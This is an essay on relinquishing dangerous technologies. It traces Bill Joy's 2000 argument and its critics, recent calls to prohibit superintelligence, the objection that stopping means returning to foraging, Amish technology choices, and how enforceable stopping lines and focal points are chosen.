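# Relinquishing dangerous technology: how a stopping point would be chosen and enforced

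## What relinquishment means and how the debate began

Relinquishment is the decision not to develop a technology, or not to seek the knowledge behind it, because of the danger it would bring. The word entered debates about technology in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired magazine urging restraint in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single atoms and molecules) and robotics. Campaigners now propose the same for superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Anyone who proposes relinquishment needs to say where development would stop and who would enforce that limit.

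Where to stop and how to enforce it are hard to decide separately. A ban on all nanotechnology is easy to state, but it forbids a great deal that people want, and someone has to enforce it against them. A ban on a handful of dangerous designs gives up far less, but inspectors must then distinguish forbidden work from permitted work that may look almost the same.

### Relinquishment and its neighbours

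Regulation lets a technology go ahead under conditions, while relinquishment puts a technology or activity off limits no matter how careful the operator is. A regulation can contain a relinquishment. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, gives the example of the biologist George Church's scheme for DNA synthesis machines. Manufacturers would sell the machines only to approved laboratories, fit them with electronic locators, program them not to make dangerous pathogens and register them with an international authority. The scheme would allow DNA synthesis to continue but rule out making certain pathogens. Fine-grained relinquishment gives up only specified dangerous designs or activities within a field, while broad relinquishment gives up the whole field.

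A moratorium is a halt declared to be temporary, with or without an end date. ETC, one of the watchdog groups that learned of these dangers from Joy's essay, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until its safety had been fully investigated and there were remedies for its social effects. Such demanding conditions can turn a moratorium into relinquishment in effect, because halting research may prevent it from ever producing the evidence needed to restart it.

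Two features of modern technology make any such line hard to draw. The better known is dual use, meaning that the same technology can serve both peaceful and destructive purposes. Nuclear power is the standard example, because the industry produces fissile material that states or terrorists could put into bombs. Gene therapy is a less obvious one. Hughes explains that researchers need a virus vigorous enough to carry a beneficial gene throughout the patient's body, and that the same vigour would make an escaped or mutated carrier dangerous.

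Entanglement is a wider condition than dual use, in which useful and dangerous technologies depend on the same knowledge, tools and industry. In *Promise and Peril*, a reply to Joy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) gives the example of medicine, which draws on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on an economy rich enough to pay for the equipment. A government that shut down one of those sciences to prevent a weapon would also lose some of the medicine. A dual-use technology at least involves a particular machine or material that can be guarded, but when technologies are deeply entangled, there may be nothing specific to guard.

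Differential technological development, the last of the neighbouring ideas, grew out of doubts about bans. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent. In a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, somebody will get round a ban, at least if the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. Bostrom accepted that an imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a destructive machine that copies itself in the open. Governments and funders can, however, influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the others. In biotechnology, this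 means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics as early as possible, and delaying biological warfare agents as long as possible.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. Their model is the preferential support that low-emission technologies already receive because they reduce a risk created by other technologies. Unlike relinquishment, such a policy still allows the dangerous technology to arrive, ideally after the defences are in place. It can also work despite considerable cheating, since even a partial delay gives more time to prepare. But it depends on developing technologies in the right order, and informed people disagree about what that order is. The campaigners for a ban want superintelligence held back, while Bostrom in 2002 counted it among the technologies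 worth having early, arguing that its dangers would have to be faced eventually and that it could help with the other dangers.

### Joy's argument

Joy was an unlikely person to make such a plea. He had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix and helped design several microprocessors, and Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay when it was published, presented him as breaking ranks with a habitually optimistic industry. His unease began with a conversation with Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and grew the following summer, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers he knew, enough for the intelligent robots that Kurzweil foresaw.

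The argument in Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, starts from self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered organism or tiny robot that copies itself can multiply beyond anyone's control. Joy knew the problem from computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables a machine or brings down a network. The same failure among living things would do physical damage, which he thought might extend to the whole biosphere. The extreme case is called "gray goo", after a scenario by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler in which artificial "bacteria" out-compete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

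The evidence for this first premise is uneven. Hughes cites Robert Freitas's estimate that self-copying nanorobots could consume the Earth's biomass in about a week, but also Freitas's finding that they would more likely starve, burn themselves up or grow slowly enough for people to respond. The evidence for the biological version is stronger. Australian researchers trying to make a viral contraceptive accidentally created a mousepox virus that was 100% lethal in mice.

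Joy's second premise was that small groups or even individuals could use genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to cause what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Building a nuclear weapon required closely guarded information and raw materials that private individuals effectively could not obtain, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large undertakings. The newer technologies, he argued, needed no large facilities or rare materials, only knowledge. Companies, rather than government laboratories, were also doing most of the work, and had strong commercial reasons to continue and little reason to publicise the dangers.

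This was a forecast in 2000, but Kurzweil, who disagreed with Joy about the remedy, also expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. By the time Hughes wrote, the genomes of influenza, plague, anthrax and other pathogens were in the public domain. However, the premise also makes Joy's own solution harder to carry out. Uranium must be mined and refined, and an inspector can look for it at either stage. Ideas can be copied freely, and as Joy put it, "Once they are out, they are out." If knowledge is all an attacker needs, then restraint has to begin before the knowledge exists and hold nearly everywhere.

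The third premise is that defence will not save us. Joy cited the writer Arthur C. Clarke on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Clarke thought that local systems might, at vast expense, stop all but a few percent of missiles, but that a national shield was nonsense. He thought a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the technology behind it would also yield weapons far worse than missiles. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He then briefly extended the argument to genetics and robotics. He wrote that these technologies are "too powerful to be shielded against in the time frame of ..." and that the side effects of any shield would be at least as dangerous as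 the threat.

That is a large conclusion to draw from two examples, and much of the later disagreement is about whether it holds. Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses, which also self-replicate and which many people once expected to destroy the networks they infect. He estimated that the protective software developed in response has kept the damage to much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. He granted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought a lethal threat would provoke a far stronger response. However, his comparison uses average losses, which are not reassuring when a single failure would be irreparable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees with Joy on this point for a world of lightly regulated AI. Defences there would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, which is a very strong requirement, although they might still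 remove some of the risks.

Hughes raised a different objection, that relinquishment would weaken defences. Vaccines, antibiotics and detectors for smallpox, anthrax and Ebola come from work with those pathogens, so a complete ban on such work would inhibit their development. The Soviet Union and several other signatories of the 1972 treaty against biological weapons secretly expanded their programmes after signing it, so a ban would not remove the need for protection. This is a strong argument against giving up whole fields. It is weaker against a ban on a particular weapon that leaves medical research alone, though weapons work and medical research are not always easy to separate.

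Joy also considered the suggestion that humanity escape by colonising space, but set it aside because most people would stay behind and the danger might well follow those who left. He concluded: "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment". He meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He recognised that this conflicted with open access to information, which he considered a fundamental value, but wrote that this value had to be re-examined if it put everyone in danger of extinction.

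Joy argued for relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives, but he considered only a few. He did not separately consider letting the technologies continue under strict international regulation, or changing the order in which they arrive. Hughes took up the first option and Bostrom the second. Anyone defending relinquishment today would have to show that both options also fail, or that they work only if they include a few outright prohibitions.

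### What Joy left open

Joy insisted that he was not a Luddite, a name that once belonged to the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s and now attaches to anyone hostile to technology. The Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably, he wrote, and he thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. (Hughes called the essay a "Luddite jeremiad" all the same.)

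Joy did not specify which technologies to give up. He wrote that people could decide this only after agreeing "as a species" on their aims and direction. In some passages the target seems narrow. His main worry about genetic engineering was that it would give someone the power to create a plague, whether on purpose or by accident, and his model of success was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. Elsewhere he treated genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as dangerous in themselves. His critics mostly attacked the broad reading, with some justification, but much of the dispute was about a proposal Joy had never clearly defined.

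### The first critics

Kurzweil has the most in common with Joy. He accepted the dangers and often defended Joy against people who thought them impossible. He said they disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that abandoning broad fields would forfeit cures and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise, but he supported fine-grained relinquishment. In 2005 he and Joy jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, which they regarded as a recipe for bioterrorism.

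Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, which advocated overcoming human limits through technology, was much less open to relinquishment. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he accepted that it would be the rational and moral choice if it drastically cut the risk of extinction while sacrificing little, but he denied that it would do either. He argued that the world's six billion people would never all agree to it, that partial compliance would leave only the irresponsible armed, and that the sick and the ageing would go without treatments that might have saved them.

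Michael Dertouzos of the MIT Laboratory for Computer Science doubted that anyone could correctly choose which technologies to forgo. In *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) he observed that the American defence research agency built the Arpanet, forerunner of the internet, to save money on computers, and that we still cannot say whether cars have been good for society overall. Kurzweil replied, in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, that we don't need to foresee every use of a technology to see that it would be dangerous if every college laboratory could make pathogens. Dertouzos also saw nothing on the research horizon that would lead to intelligent machines and advised waiting for firmer evidence. AI has since advanced much further than he expected, which supports his point about foresight but rather undermines his advice to wait.

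James Hughes, a public policy scholar at Trinity College in Hartford, agreed with Joy that the threats were real and warranted dramatic action. But he thought moratoria "cannot and will not be implemented", and proposed global regulation instead, with inspections and penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He admitted that this might sound as unrealistic as abolition. Such regulation would need more invasive monitoring than the world has managed for nuclear power, so deciding who would enforce the rules is nearly as difficult under Hughes's proposal as under Joy's.

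### The revival for superintelligence

The proposal has returned for AI. In March 2025 Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* argued for closing "the gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across all cognitive work. Late that year the Future of Life Institute, in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety, in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. Unlike Joy, the institute specified both what to give up and the conditions for resuming it, and it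 wanted work on other, useful AI tools to continue.

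## Whether stopping would mean a return to hunter-gatherer society

Joy wanted to give up a few dangerous technologies and keep the rest of modern life, and the Future of Life Institute wants the same for superintelligence. A common objection is that people who refuse further technology because it is dangerous have no consistent place to stop. They would have to give up industry, then farming, and live by hunting and gathering, as everyone did until roughly 10,000 years ago. If that were true, almost nobody would accept relinquishment, and there would be no point in discussing treaties or inspectors.

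### Two versions of the objection

Two separate arguments lead to this conclusion. The dependence version starts from entanglement, and in its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. Dangerous technologies draw on the same sciences, tools and industries as useful ones.
2. As long as those shared foundations exist, someone will eventually use them to build the dangerous technologies.
3. The only reliable way to prevent the dangerous technologies is therefore to dismantle the foundations.
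4. The useful technologies would disappear too, and people would be left with whatever small groups can make and repair by hand.

The regress version is about the order in which technologies arrived:

1. Each stage of technology gives people the means to reach the next, and usually a motive. Farming produced surplus food, the surplus fed craftsmen and scholars, and their work led in time to engines and computers.
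2. Anyone who refuses a technology because of what it may lead to has the same reason to refuse whatever led to that technology.
3. No stage differs enough from the one before it to justify stopping there.
4. A consistent refuser must therefore go back to the time before the first stage, which means foraging.

The dependence version alone does not imply a return to foraging, since peasants with hand tools can farm without industry. Only the regress version implies that. People can easily confuse the two and take the obvious interdependence of modern industries as evidence that stopping would lead back to the Stone Age.

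### Where the arguments come from

The best-known statement of the dependence version comes from Ted Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley. As Moen recounts in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Kaczynski killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. He then sent two newspapers a 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), and threatened to intensify the killings if they did not publish it. In it he called modern technology "a unified system in which all parts are dependent on one another" and used medicine as his example.

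Kaczynski did not think that people had to return to foraging. His main complaint was that technology destroys freedom, and once industry had gone, he expected people to live as "peasants or herdsmen or fishermen or hunters". But he concluded that reform was hopeless, because people who keep some technology for a good purpose end up keeping most of it. For example, revolutionaries who wanted social justice as well as an end to industry would need a central organisation to enforce it. That organisation would need rapid transport and communications, and therefore the industries that supply them.

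Kurzweil took his medical illustration of entanglement from this manifesto. In his reply to Joy, he attributed the passage to "one observer" and named Kaczynski only afterwards. He thought Kaczynski was right that the benefits and dangers of technology are deeply entangled, but wrong about which weighs more. He also argued that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a field, because it results from a trend towards smaller components across all technology. On that reasoning, preventing nanotechnology would mean stopping a large part of modern engineering. But his example of a life people would not want to go back to was the poverty and disease of two centuries ago, long after the invention of farming. He also still favoured fine-grained relinquishment, which makes sense only if people can separate at least some dangerous designs from everything else.

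Other writers have accepted parts of the dependence version without wanting to abolish anything. In *The Unabomber Was Right*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly condemned the bombing but agreed with Kaczynski that technology behaves as a whole system with tendencies of its own. Max More, of the Extropy Institute, assumed that Joy's proposal to give up genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would "presumably" extend to any enabling or related technologies, which would turn a ban on three fields into a ban on much of science.

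*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technological progress will come to depend on AI. The essayist expects AI that can substitute for human labour to drive nearly all innovation and growth, so that stopping it "really would be like halting technology itself". The essayist compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, when electricity was also just one technology among many. A separate argument in the essay concerns hunter-gatherers. The essayist writes that farming would have felt like an existential risk to a foraging tribe, and that war, slavery and displacement did wipe out whole foraging cultures. The essayist is still glad that farming spread and would accept a similar exchange now. This second argument is about whose survival matters and has no bearing on whether a halt would send anyone back to foraging.

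In everyday arguments, people usually make this objection more briefly, by telling a critic of some technology to go and live in a cave, or by saying that if everyone had thought that way we would still be living in caves. LibrarianShipwreck's *Why don't you go live in a cave?* (2018) calls this a straw man, because people who criticise Facebook are not asking to abolish electricity. It also calls the objection a slippery slope and a false choice between accepting every new device and returning to the Stone Age. Many twentieth-century critics did talk about a return to the Stone Age, but they were warning that nuclear war might cause one, and they thought continuing was more likely to lead there than stopping.

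Most critics of technology want to keep most of it, which is a good answer to the taunt that stopping would mean a return to hunter-gatherer society. It does not answer Kaczynski, who knew what these critics wanted but argued that they could not keep most technology while giving up the rest.

### People who accept the conclusion

A few people would welcome a return to foraging. Gizmodo's *Why Do the Anarcho-Primitivists Want to Abolish Civilization?*, an interview with the philosopher John Zerzan, describes his movement as favouring "complete technological relinquishment and a return to a hunter-gatherer lifestyle". Writers rarely connect relinquishment with hunter-gatherers so explicitly, but this description covers one small group and is not evidence that Joy or anyone else is committed to the same thing.

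Zerzan wants mass society to break up into communities small enough for everyone to meet face to face. He accepts simple tools that need little division of labour and rejects systems that make people depend on experts. When an interviewer asked why he would not stop at farming, he replied that domesticating plants and animals began an unbroken progression of control over nature, which has now reached the molecular level with nanotechnology. He thus uses the regress argument as a reason to go back. Zerzan opposes violence and hopes that people will give up civilisation voluntarily, but he doubts that a few enthusiasts could do it alone, because the surrounding society "infects everything".

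His account of forager life is too rosy. He told Gizmodo that early humans generally did not have to work much. Kelly reviewed the anthropology in *The World Without Technology*, another Technium essay, and found that the well-known estimate of three or four hours' work a day rests partly on groups who went back to foraging for only a few weeks. A broader range of studies found that foragers spent about six hours a day getting food. Some groups gathered more than 2,100 calories a day, while others managed 1,500 to 1,800, and nearly all went through hungry seasons that could kill young children. Kelly, who had stayed with such groups, did not find the life brutish. He also pointed out that no one sells a car to fly out and join a foraging tribe, though any adult with a job could do so within days.

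Primitivists disagree about how far back to go. According to Knabb (2001), in *The Poverty of Primitivism*, they find flaws in each period they consider, so "the dividing line keeps getting pushed farther back". Some blame the Industrial Revolution and admire hand craftsmanship, others blame farming, and still others blame language and rational thought. A few, Knabb added, think the human race should extinguish itself for the sake of other species. Zerzan regards language, number, art and the sense of time as barriers between people and reality, although he admits that his criticism of language is speculative. Godesky (2005), himself a primitivist, acknowledged the disagreement in *5 Common Objections to Primitivism*. He argued that some level of technology must be sustainable, since every known people has had some, but that primitivists differ greatly over which level.

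Primitivists never settle on a stopping point because they object to very general features of civilisation, such as control, specialisation and dependence on others, and traces of these can be found in every period. Their example doesn't show that relinquishing dangerous technology would lead back to hunter-gatherer society. Joy's test was whether a technology could let a small group cause mass destruction, which would not rule out pottery or the plough.

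### How many people foraging could feed

The case against a general return to foraging rests on population size, whether or not foragers were happy. In *The Technium*, Kelly gives an estimate of 8 million people worldwide just before farming began, and the physicist Tom Murphy uses a round figure of 10 million in *Babylonian Banter*. There are now more than 8 billion people, about a thousand times as many.

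Both figures are for the number of foragers who were alive, and the land may have been able to feed more. However, foragers had by then spread to every continent except Antarctica, so they had probably filled much of the good territory. Even if the Earth could support ten times Kelly's number of foragers, only about one in a hundred people alive today could live by foraging.

Writers who otherwise disagree accept that today's population could not survive by hunting and gathering. Murphy, who regards farming as a likely ecological dead end, writes that the Earth cannot sustain 8 billion hunter-gatherers and expects people to go on growing food for many generations. Godesky calls it undeniable that today's population depends on modern civilisation, but believes that civilisation will collapse anyway and that billions will die when it does. Knabb quotes an interview in which Kaczynski said that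 by working for the collapse of industry, "in effect you are killing a lot of people". Knabb's primitivist opponent, John Filiss, replied that the transition would take many generations. A gradual decline in births would avoid the deaths, but people would need farms, transport and medicine throughout the transition.

If relinquishment led to a return to foraging, it would kill far more people than most of the dangers it is meant to prevent.

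### Whether refusing the next step undoes the earlier ones

Kaczynski himself supplied some of the best evidence about how technologies depend on one another. Near the end of *Industrial Society and Its Future*, he distinguished small-scale technology, which a small community can use without outside help, from organisation-dependent technology, which needs a large society behind it. After the fall of Rome, village craftsmen could still build water wheels and smiths could still make steel, but the aqueducts fell into disrepair and people forgot how to build Roman roads. A refrigerator is a modern example of organisation-dependent technology. To build one, a few villagers would need factory-made parts, a suitable gas, a generator and a lot of copper wire.

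He used these examples to show that industrial technology would be slow to recover after a collapse. They also show that dependence between technologies mostly runs in one direction. Without copper wire, people would lose refrigerators and much else, but they would still have wire, generators and steel if nobody had ever invented the refrigerator. Joy and the campaigners against superintelligence want to forgo things that nobody has yet built, so no existing technology can depend on them.

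A technology becomes harder to give up once people depend on it. Kaczynski gives the example of the car, which at first took nothing away from people who preferred to walk. Then cities spread out to suit drivers, and most people could no longer live within walking distance of their work. A society that refuses a technology early gives up only the benefits it hoped for, while one that waits may have to rebuild its cities. So the argument that people depend on technology has some force against abolishing what is already in wide use, but much less against not building something new.

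Kaczynski also wrote that medical *progress* depends on progress in other sciences, but this doesn't show that stopping research would take away existing medicine. He may well be right about progress, and slowing it would be a serious loss for people who are ill. Doctors would still have the vaccines, anaesthetics and operations that they have today. Some existing treatments do need continuing research, because bacteria become resistant to old antibiotics. A society that gave up all research would therefore lose some of its medicine over time, but giving up research on a single weapon would not have this effect.

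The comparison with electricity fails for a similar reason. A world that had paused electricity in 1880 would be far poorer than ours, but it would still have had steam engines, railways and cheap steel. The essayist's argument is about growth, and an economy that stops growing stays the same size. In the comments on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, one reader predicted that even if AI systems became no more intelligent after 2027, economic growth would still rise above 5% a year as companies adapted existing systems to robots and other uses. The essayist disputed parts of this forecast, but both were arguing about how fast the economy would grow during a pause.

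Kaczynski's stronger argument is that partial bans do not last. Laws and customs change, he argued, and a forbidden technology "would remain waiting" until they did. Even if a society managed to prohibit the genetic engineering of human beings, he expected the prohibition to break down eventually. He thought the only lasting remedy was to wreck the industrial base so thoroughly that rebuilding it would take centuries.

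The second premise of the dependence version is that someone will eventually build whatever the foundations allow. This is a serious claim about politics and enforcement. Still, a ban that collapses after fifty years delays the technology by fifty years, and people keep their hospitals in the meantime. Total abolition would be at least as hard to enforce as a ban on one technology. Kaczynski wanted revolutionaries to attack industry in all countries at once, and he admitted that they might instead leave dictators in control of what remained. He nevertheless thought this would be easier than restraining one branch of technology, because he believed people make greater sacrifices for the vision of a new world than to avoid a harm. He cited the French and Russian revolutions as evidence, but neither led a country to abandon industry, and the Soviet government went on to industrialise very quickly.

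### Whether every line is arbitrary

The weakest step in the regress version is the claim that a reason for refusing one technology is equally a reason for refusing everything that led to it. Suppose a government forbids laboratories to engineer a more lethal smallpox virus. Microscopes helped make such work possible, but if the ban on the virus holds, banning microscopes as well would save nobody. The reason for the ban justifies restricting earlier technologies only as far as is necessary to make the ban work. Sometimes that means restricting more than anyone would like, because the final step is too easy to hide, but it hardly ever means giving up farming.

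There is more truth in the claim that no stage differs sharply from the one before it. Technologies do develop gradually, and any exact limit will look odd beside one slightly higher or lower. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult either, yet countries set a voting age, and no one concludes that they must let infants vote or let nobody vote. There are good reasons to have a voting age even though choosing 18 over 17 is partly arbitrary. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. A heap is plainly different from a single grain, even though removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

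Murphy asks exactly when the ruin of the Earth's ecology became all but certain. He starts with the Big Bang and moves forward through the origin of life and the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs to fire, flint tools, farming, writing and money. He decides that nobody is clever enough to settle the matter, but he still draws a practical line between fire and farming. He is much more suspicious of farming, because humans used fire for well over a million years without wrecking their surroundings, and farming has existed for only about 10,000. This judgement is open to dispute, but he has a reason for it and did not need to find the exact point first.

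The regress also has a causal form, which is the worry that even a line that was reasonable at first will move. Kaczynski told a story about two neighbours, one much stronger than the other. The strong neighbour demands some of the weak one's land, agrees to take half of what he asked for, and comes back later for more. After enough compromises he owns everything. Kaczynski argued that technology encroaches on freedom in the same way, because each advance looks desirable on its own. Few people would have refused the telephone, and few will refuse a treatment that removes a hereditary disease.

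Many historical cases fit this pattern, and anyone who designs a halt should worry about it. But the drift is towards more technology, so campaigners have reason to fear that a limit on AI would loosen a little each year until it had no effect. The hunter-gatherer objection requires the opposite drift, in which people who refuse one machine go on to refuse electricity and then farming. Apart from a few primitivist writers, it is hard to find anyone who has gone that far, even in theory.

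### Foraging as a stopping point

If a stage is unsafe to stop at because it leads to the next one, then foraging is unsafe too, since it led to farming several times among people who had no contact with each other. According to Murphy, farming began independently in several parts of the world soon after the climate became stable about 12,000 years ago. The usual examples include the Middle East, China, Mexico and New Guinea. The objection therefore rules out even foraging, the one stage where it supposes a consistent refuser could stop.

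Foragers also depend on technology. Kelly's essay describes stone scrapers from 2.5 million years ago, followed much later by spear-throwers, fish-hooks, traps and sewn hides. He notes that no known tribe has lived without at least a few tools, and that our species would die out without some of its inventions. Foragers also kept improving their equipment. Warm clothing let them live in the Arctic, and fishing gear let them live on the coasts. Anyone who objects to technology because it leads to more technology would therefore have to object to foragers' tools too, even the needle.

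Murphy makes the best case for foraging as a stopping point. He argues that it lasted for an immense time, and that farming became widespread only in the unusually steady climate that followed the ice ages. If the climate becomes unstable again, large-scale farming might not return. Fossil fuels also took many millions of years to form, so they could not power a second industrial revolution. This is speculative, but Murphy offers a reason why a future foraging world might behave differently from the last one. He also calculates that if it did not, ten million people who took up farming and doubled in number every 2,000 years, a growth rate of only 0.035% a year, would reach 10 billion in 20,000 years. The real increase took about half that time.

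The farmer and writer Chris Smaje replied to Murphy that many people lived for generations in local farming societies that did not become expanding, predatory states. Murphy doubted that such societies could survive beside more aggressive neighbours. Their dispute treats the durability of a stage as a matter of degree, which depends on climate, resources and rivals. Once someone defends foraging on the ground that it would last a long time, the regress is no longer all-or-nothing. People can then defend other stopping points in the same way, and compare how long each would last and what it would require them to give up.

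### How the Amish choose

The Amish, a Christian people who live mainly in the United States, have been choosing among technologies for more than a century. Their practice is more selective than drawing the line at industrialisation, which is how Zerzan's interviewer at Gizmodo described it. Many Amish communities forbid families to own a car but let them pay a neighbour to drive them. They may refuse electricity from the public grid but run workshop tools on compressed air from a diesel engine. They may also allow a telephone in a shed at the end of the lane but not in the kitchen.

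The local church district, usually a few dozen families, makes the decision. Each district has an *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten code of conduct that covers clothing, worship and machines. Ordained leaders guide the discussion, and the baptised members reaffirm the code before communion, normally twice a year. Districts decide separately, so neighbouring ones can reach different decisions about the same device. Leaders also watch how a new device affects the families who try it, and districts have allowed some things they once refused and banned others they had tolerated.

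The Amish judge a technology by what it will do to the community, including whether it would scatter families, encourage pride or draw members into the outside world. A car makes it easy to work, shop and make friends far away, so it threatens a congregation whose members live within a buggy ride of each other. An occasional hired lift does much less harm. Physical danger has little to do with the decision, and buggies on modern roads are not especially safe.

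Amish church members accept the code when they choose baptism, usually in their late teens or early twenties. A member who breaks it first gets a private warning and may then have to confess before the congregation. If the person refuses, the church can excommunicate and shun them, and other members will then not eat at the same table or do ordinary business with them. Shunning can mean losing family, friends and livelihood together, but people who leave before baptism do not face it. Most young people join, and with large families the Amish population has doubled about every twenty years.

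These facts count heavily against the regress version. The Amish set limits on technology that look arbitrary to outsiders, disagree with each other about where those limits belong, and sometimes move them. Yet in more than a century they have neither gone back to foraging nor adopted every new technology. They show that a group can keep to a vague and disputed limit if it has a settled way of making decisions and a penalty that members take seriously.

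The Amish are much weaker evidence against the dependence version. Amish farmers and carpenters buy diesel engines, steel, glass and medicines made by others. They go to modern hospitals and sell furniture and food to customers who arrive by car. A country made up only of Amish districts would have to produce all this itself or do without it. The Amish also refuse to *use* certain things, while relinquishment means that nobody develops them. A district that turns down the car loses little if the rest of the country keeps driving. It has no power over the rest of the country and does not need any, because a neighbour's car cannot destroy an Amish congregation the way a neighbour's engineered virus could. Shunning works among a few dozen families who have known each other since childhood, but governments have nothing like it to use on each other.

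### Where refusal becomes expensive

The objection still holds for general-purpose inputs, meaning materials, tools and knowledge that people use for many unrelated things. If inspectors can stop a danger at the final product, most of the economy can ignore the ban. If the product is too easy to make or hide, they have to control one of the inputs needed to make it, which also burdens everyone else who uses that input.

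Many proposals for pausing AI would limit the supply of the specialised chips that companies use to train large models. In the discussion under *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a commenter expected growth to continue through robots, which need no great advance in machine intelligence. The essayist replied that a chip shortage would slow robots too, because developers train them partly in simulation, which takes a great deal of computing. The essayist conceded that the effect would be smaller than on language models, because a lack of data limits robotics more than a lack of computing power does. A halt aimed at one kind of AI would therefore also slow another kind that nobody had meant to stop.

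Kurzweil argued that many separate projects with different aims were making components smaller, so there was no central nanotechnology programme for a government to close. Preventing the whole field would have required interfering with ordinary chipmaking and medical research. This is a strong reason against stopping the whole field, but a much weaker one against forbidding machines that copy themselves in the open environment, since chipmakers and doctors have no need to build them.

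How much a society must give up to stop a dangerous technology depends on how many people use the last input that inspectors can realistically control for other purposes. For nuclear weapons, that input is enriched uranium or plutonium, which few industries need. For an engineered disease, it may be equipment found in any good biology laboratory, and controlling it would hinder medicine.

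## What a stopping point can consist of

Few dangerous technologies depend on a material as easy to guard as enriched uranium, so people who want to halt them usually have to base the stopping point on something else.

### Kinds of line

The broadest kind of stopping point covers a whole field, as when ETC asked for a halt to all nanotechnology research. Other people have tried to withhold specific knowledge. In late 2011, a board that advises the American government on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu viruses that researchers had altered to spread through the air between ferrets. The board relented a few months later, and revised versions of both papers appeared in 2012 with the methods included.

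A line can also follow a property of the design. Engineers might agree, for example, to build no machine that could copy itself in the wild, but remain free to build other small machines. A ban on an activity covers something people do, whatever equipment they use. Most European countries forbid gene editing that a patient's descendants would inherit, but allow editing that affects only the patient. A ban on a capability, such as the proposed ban on superintelligence, covers what the finished product can do, however its makers achieved it. Negotiators can also set a threshold on the measured quantity of something the work requires. Under the nuclear agreement of 2015, Iran accepted a ceiling of 300 kilograms on its stock of low-enriched uranium, and several proposals for AI would cap the computing used to train a model.

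People usually fear a capability, but nobody can be sure a product has it until the product exists. Inputs come earlier and are easier to count, though they are only a rough guide to danger. Some arrangements, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, combine the two. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and inspectors check this by accounting for their uranium and plutonium.

### Four tests

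A good line does reasonably well on four tests:

1. It separates the danger from the uses worth keeping.
2. Outsiders can observe when someone crosses it.
3. It stays meaningful as technique improves.
4. The parties can converge on it without endless bargaining.

In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) give an example of an unclear line. A committee of the American National Academies accepted human gene editing for serious diseases but not for others. Everyone agrees that sickle cell disease is serious, but people disagree about deafness or extreme shortness. Researchers could move from one condition to the next without ever clearly crossing the line.

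The same article praises the line between edits that descendants inherit and edits that they do not, and says it has held for 50 years. That is slightly too generous. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. His work clearly crossed the line, but the public learned of it only after the girls were born, from a journalist and from He himself. Even when a line is clear, other people may not notice that someone is crossing it.

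American export controls on fast computers did badly on the test of technique. Officials set the threshold for a fast computer in operations per second, and they had to raise it repeatedly as ordinary machines overtook it. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop computer as powerful enough to fall under the controls.

### Focal points

The idea behind the last test comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people how they would meet someone in New York if the two had agreed on a day but not a place or time, and could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places would have worked as well, but each person had to guess what the other would guess, and the booth stood out. Schelling called such an answer a focal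 point.

Rivals who can talk to each other have a related problem. Each would accept any of several limits rather than have none, and each knows that the other would too, so both keep pressing for the limit that suits them best. They can settle the matter by choosing a limit that stands out from the rest. Schelling's example was poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe did not use on the battlefield in the Second World War. Banning gas entirely is a simple rule, whereas a rule allowing some gas would have had to specify how much, where and against whom, and any answer would have been as open to dispute as another.

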